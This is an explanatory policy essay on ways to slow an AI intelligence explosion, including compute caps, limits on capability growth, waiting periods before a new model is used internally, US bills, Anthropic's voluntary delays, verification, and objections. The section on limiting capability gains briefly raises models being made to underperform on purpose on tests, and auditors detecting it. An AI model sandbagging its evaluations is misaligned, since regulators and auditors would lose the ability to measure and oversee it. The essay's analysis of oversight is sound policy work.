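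Growing compute also weakens the 5% limit. After 20 months, 5% of the developer's compute equals half of its total compute at the start. Freezing total compute prevents this, which is why the two rules together delay AI far more than either does alone.

Waiting periods slow AI progress modestly, because the developer continues its research with an older model while the new one is on hold. They slow it more when AI is improving quickly, since the older model is then much worse than the new one. The AI Futures Project sees it as an advantage that the rule would slow a fast takeoff most.

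### Why a compute cap may leave software progress running

After AI has fully automated its own research, a cap on compute may do less than the table suggests. The growth equation for software efficiency, *A*, was

growth rate of A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

where *C* is the compute that runs the AI researchers. In the worked example, λ was 0.6 and β was 0.4. Software became about a thousand times as efficient in 35 months, and progress accelerated throughout. That example already held *C* constant, so a law that froze compute would change nothing.

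Halving *C* would reduce the growth rate to 66% of what it was (0.5^0.6), and the thousandfold gain would take 53 months. Stretching the gain to ten years would require removing 87% of the chips, and progress would still accelerate. To keep the growth rate constant, the regulator would have to remove another 21% of the remaining chips every time software efficiency doubled. After ten doublings, only a tenth of the original chips would be left.

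A cap on the size of training runs has a similar weakness. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the largest legal training run will have three times as much effective compute as it did the year before. The developer can also keep using its other chips to run AI researchers and experiments. At this ordinary pace of software progress, a thousandfold gain in effective compute would take 6.3 years under such a cap, compared with three years if hardware and spending also grew. If AI made software progress ten times as fast, the same gain under the cap would take less than eight months.

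Limits on experiments might work much better. Ho and Whitfill's simplest correction puts returns to research effort well below 1 if experiment compute stops growing. Software progress would then slow down by itself, so freezing experiment compute would be enough. Whether a compute cap works therefore depends largely on how well AI researchers can manage without more experiments, which is unresolved. To be sure of slowing AI, a government would have to limit something besides chips.

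### Limiting capability gains and internal use

A limit on how much capabilities may grow each year sets the length of takeoff most directly. If superintelligence needs a thousand times the effective compute of AGI and the law allows a tenfold gain each year, takeoff lasts at least three years, however many AI researchers a developer has. If the law allows only a threefold gain, takeoff lasts more than six years.

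But regulators have to measure capability to enforce this rule. The AI Futures Project suggests using something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some tests kept private so that companies can't train for them. A company might make its models underperform on purpose, though the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on the test tasks. A harder problem is that there is no good measure of ability far above the human level, so the rule would be harder to enforce during takeoff than before AGI.

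Governments could also require approval, or a minimum wait, before a company uses a new model for its own research. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), new frontier models would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to improve the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. It has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

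A 90-day wait would set a minimum generation time of three months, even if AI learned to train its successors in a day. In the earlier worked example, this minimum added three months to the time needed for a thousandfold gain in software efficiency and about two years to the time needed for a millionfold gain. So the proposed wait would prevent the most extreme explosions but barely affect moderate ones. Anthropic's 14-day wait is too short to matter much in either case, unless new generations arrive every few weeks.

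As with human review of code, developers could avoid some of the delay by changing more in each generation, unless approval took longer for bigger changes.

### Bills in Congress

None of the US proposals is law. As of early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The SAFE AI Act would affect speed most. It would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow and would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but it is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That would do little to slow takeoff if the company could still use the model for its own research.

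Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill in September, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. If it worked everywhere, AI would never reach superintelligence. That requires a ban on precursors, because a law that took effect only once superintelligence existed would come too late. But banning precursors also makes the bill harder to pass, because a broad list of precursor traits could cover AI that people already use.

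In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Its effect would depend on how the law defined recursive self-improvement. A ban on any AI help with building AI would be as drastic as denying AI all access to code. If the law covered only AI that builds its successor with no human involvement, a company could automate almost all of the work and keep a few people to approve the results.

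### Anthropic's threshold and its promises

The early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. METR thought the company's July models might already have crossed it. Anthropic has to address the threshold in its risk reports, but crossing it doesn't automatically stop training.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that organisers of a Center for AI Safety statement against the company later cited that decision. The training delay reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) is therefore voluntary, and Anthropic could end it at any time.

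In June, Anthropic said that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that a single company could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change which company was ahead. By November, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", although he still wanted the industry to slow down. Anthropic's offer to join a slowdown has some value, but it depends on a verification system that nobody has built yet.

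The existing industry agreement doesn't set a speed limit. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as telling the companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. Audits could still help enforce a speed limit if Congress passed one.

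### Delaying superintelligence to 2040

The most ambitious detailed proposal is Plan A, the course of events recommended in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal. The two countries regulate frontier AI together, so neither has to worry that the other will cut corners and race ahead.

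A ten-year delay is far longer than any waiting period could produce, and it needs an agreement that lasts through several changes of government. So far, the United States has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed but which is much less than joint regulation. The AI Futures Project has since suggested that the United States might start with domestic rules and expand them into an international agreement.

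### Checking that companies have slowed down

Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and use chips that also have many ordinary uses. A developer that secretly continued during a pause could take the lead. Arms control treaties have solved similar problems, but governments took decades to build the necessary trust and inspection systems. An agreement on AI would also have to specify what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

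Inspecting a known company is easier than finding a secret project. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each developer with the same kind of access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic has begun to do this. The evaluators could see which jobs are running on the company's chips and ask staff about anything suspicious.

Regulators would still have to classify each computing job by its purpose. A company required to spend 70% of its compute on customers might get an outside firm to generate training data with its models, then buy the data. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on data from their customers' use. It also expects regulators to find it very hard to tell safety research from capability research, since many projects are both.

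To discourage companies from using compute reserved for safety research to improve capabilities, the AI Futures Project proposes making them publish the code and results of that research. A company that misused the compute would then pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments, making the experiments less useful. The project suggests starting with a requirement of about 5% of compute and raising it if the system works.

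A total pause is easier to check than a partial slowdown, because any large training run breaks the rule. But even under a pause, people could keep making existing models cheaper to run, and companies could stockpile data for later. Some of the delayed progress would then happen soon after the pause ended.

### Rivals a few months behind

An American slowdown would last only until another country caught up. Gan uses estimates that put the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. If the leader stopped, the rival would need about a year to catch up, which is longer than the lead because the rival could no longer learn as much from the leader's newer models. The AI Futures Project argues that pacing in the United States would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer new methods to steal.

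China also has less computing power. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) reports that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. If the leading Chinese developer had 7% of the leading American developer's computing power and equally good software, and λ were 0.6, it would progress at about a fifth of the American pace. Comparing two data centres doesn't measure the national gap, though, and Chinese developers may be able to combine several sites or rent chips abroad.

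The United States could therefore plausibly slow down alone for about a year, but not for ten. The compute gap could extend that year, because a rival that caught up might then advance more slowly with less compute. The gap would help less if China built more chips during the slowdown. Plan A avoids this limit on acting alone by including China from the start.

### Antitrust claims

American companies also risk breaking antitrust law if they agree to slow down. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's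 Sam Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and argue that safety talks can be structured without one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most antitrust experts who answered the Chamber's question also opposed an exemption but welcomed official guidance.

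Antitrust law is a larger obstacle to voluntary pacing than to most other safety work. An agreement between competitors to delay products is harder to defend than an agreement to share test results, because a delay directly deprives customers of those products. A speed limit set by Congress would largely avoid this problem, since each company would be obeying a law rather than an agreement with its competitors.

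### Laws that start too late

Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after the bill passed. In Gan's full-speed scenario, AI takes the same 18 months to go from doing all of a company's coding to outperforming top experts at virtually everything. If Congress passed the bill at the start of that period, most of its measures would take effect only at the end. If superintelligence followed AGI in less than a year, as Davidson forecast in 2023, a law with the same delay that passed when AGI arrived would take effect after superintelligence already existed.

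GovAI therefore wants governments to prepare their response in advance and activate it when evidence of an intelligence explosion appears. Companies would report how much of their research AI does and how fast their algorithms are improving, so officials could see an explosion beginning. This would work only if the law already specified what officials may do next, since a report that the pace has doubled is of little use if Congress then needs two years to respond.

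The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require companies to slow down today with little preparation, although more preparation would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective. A crude pause could hold for a few months while officials hired evaluators and worked out a more precise rule. The pause would also give companies a strong reason to help finish that work.

### The case against slowing

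Slowing AI delays its benefits. Amodei, who wants a slowdown, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Amodei is right about the cures, even a one-year delay would mean many more deaths.

How much customers lose depends on the rule. Under Gan's policy of learning first and putting all spare compute into safety research, they get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the total value of AI services over five years. Among versions with a guarantee based on the assumed productivity of safety research, the smallest loss is 4.1% over five years, but customers lose about half the value in the first two. A rule that reserves 70% of compute for customers would initially give them more than the 45% they get in Gan's scenario without rules. They would wait longer for better models but could use existing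 ones more.

A year without a better AI model may do little to delay new treatments if slow drug trials are the bottleneck, but it delays them by the full year if researchers are still waiting for AI to discover the right drug.

Another objection is that governments could abuse the power to stop a developer. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its favourite option, the cap on risk, has this problem, because estimates of risk are subjective and officials could use them to punish a company they disliked. Fixed shares of compute are harder to abuse because they apply equally to every frontier company, but they are worse at directing the delay to the most dangerous period and would slow harmless progress as well.

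Companies could abuse a slowdown too. Karpf objects to letting the AI industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed a slowdown. A limit that held every company to the same yearly gain would help preserve the leader's advantage. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* likewise argues that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace. The risk of abuse is a good reason for elected governments to set any limits, but it doesn't show that limits are a bad idea.

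The case for slowing down depends on how people use the extra time, and some critics doubt they would use it well. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He now expects an extra year or two of research on current models to reduce the risk greatly. But in Gan's model, if safety research achieves nothing, limiting capability research to 7.7% of compute raises the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points, because people spend longer living with dangerous systems.

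A slowdown could lead to a faster takeoff later, because companies that keep buying chips during a pause can use them all when it ends. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's warning that this could happen if an international agreement collapsed. Governments could reduce the danger by limiting the production of chips as well as their use, or by lifting the limits gradually. Neither would help much if a country that already had the chips suddenly left the agreement.

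People who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly may see no reason to accept any of these drawbacks. The AI Futures Project argues that they should object least to a waiting period, since it has little effect unless new models are much better at research than old ones. That is mostly right, but the rule would already have a drawback. With a nine-month wait, AI companies in December 2026 could use only models that had finished training by early March, so Anthropic could not use any model it had trained since.
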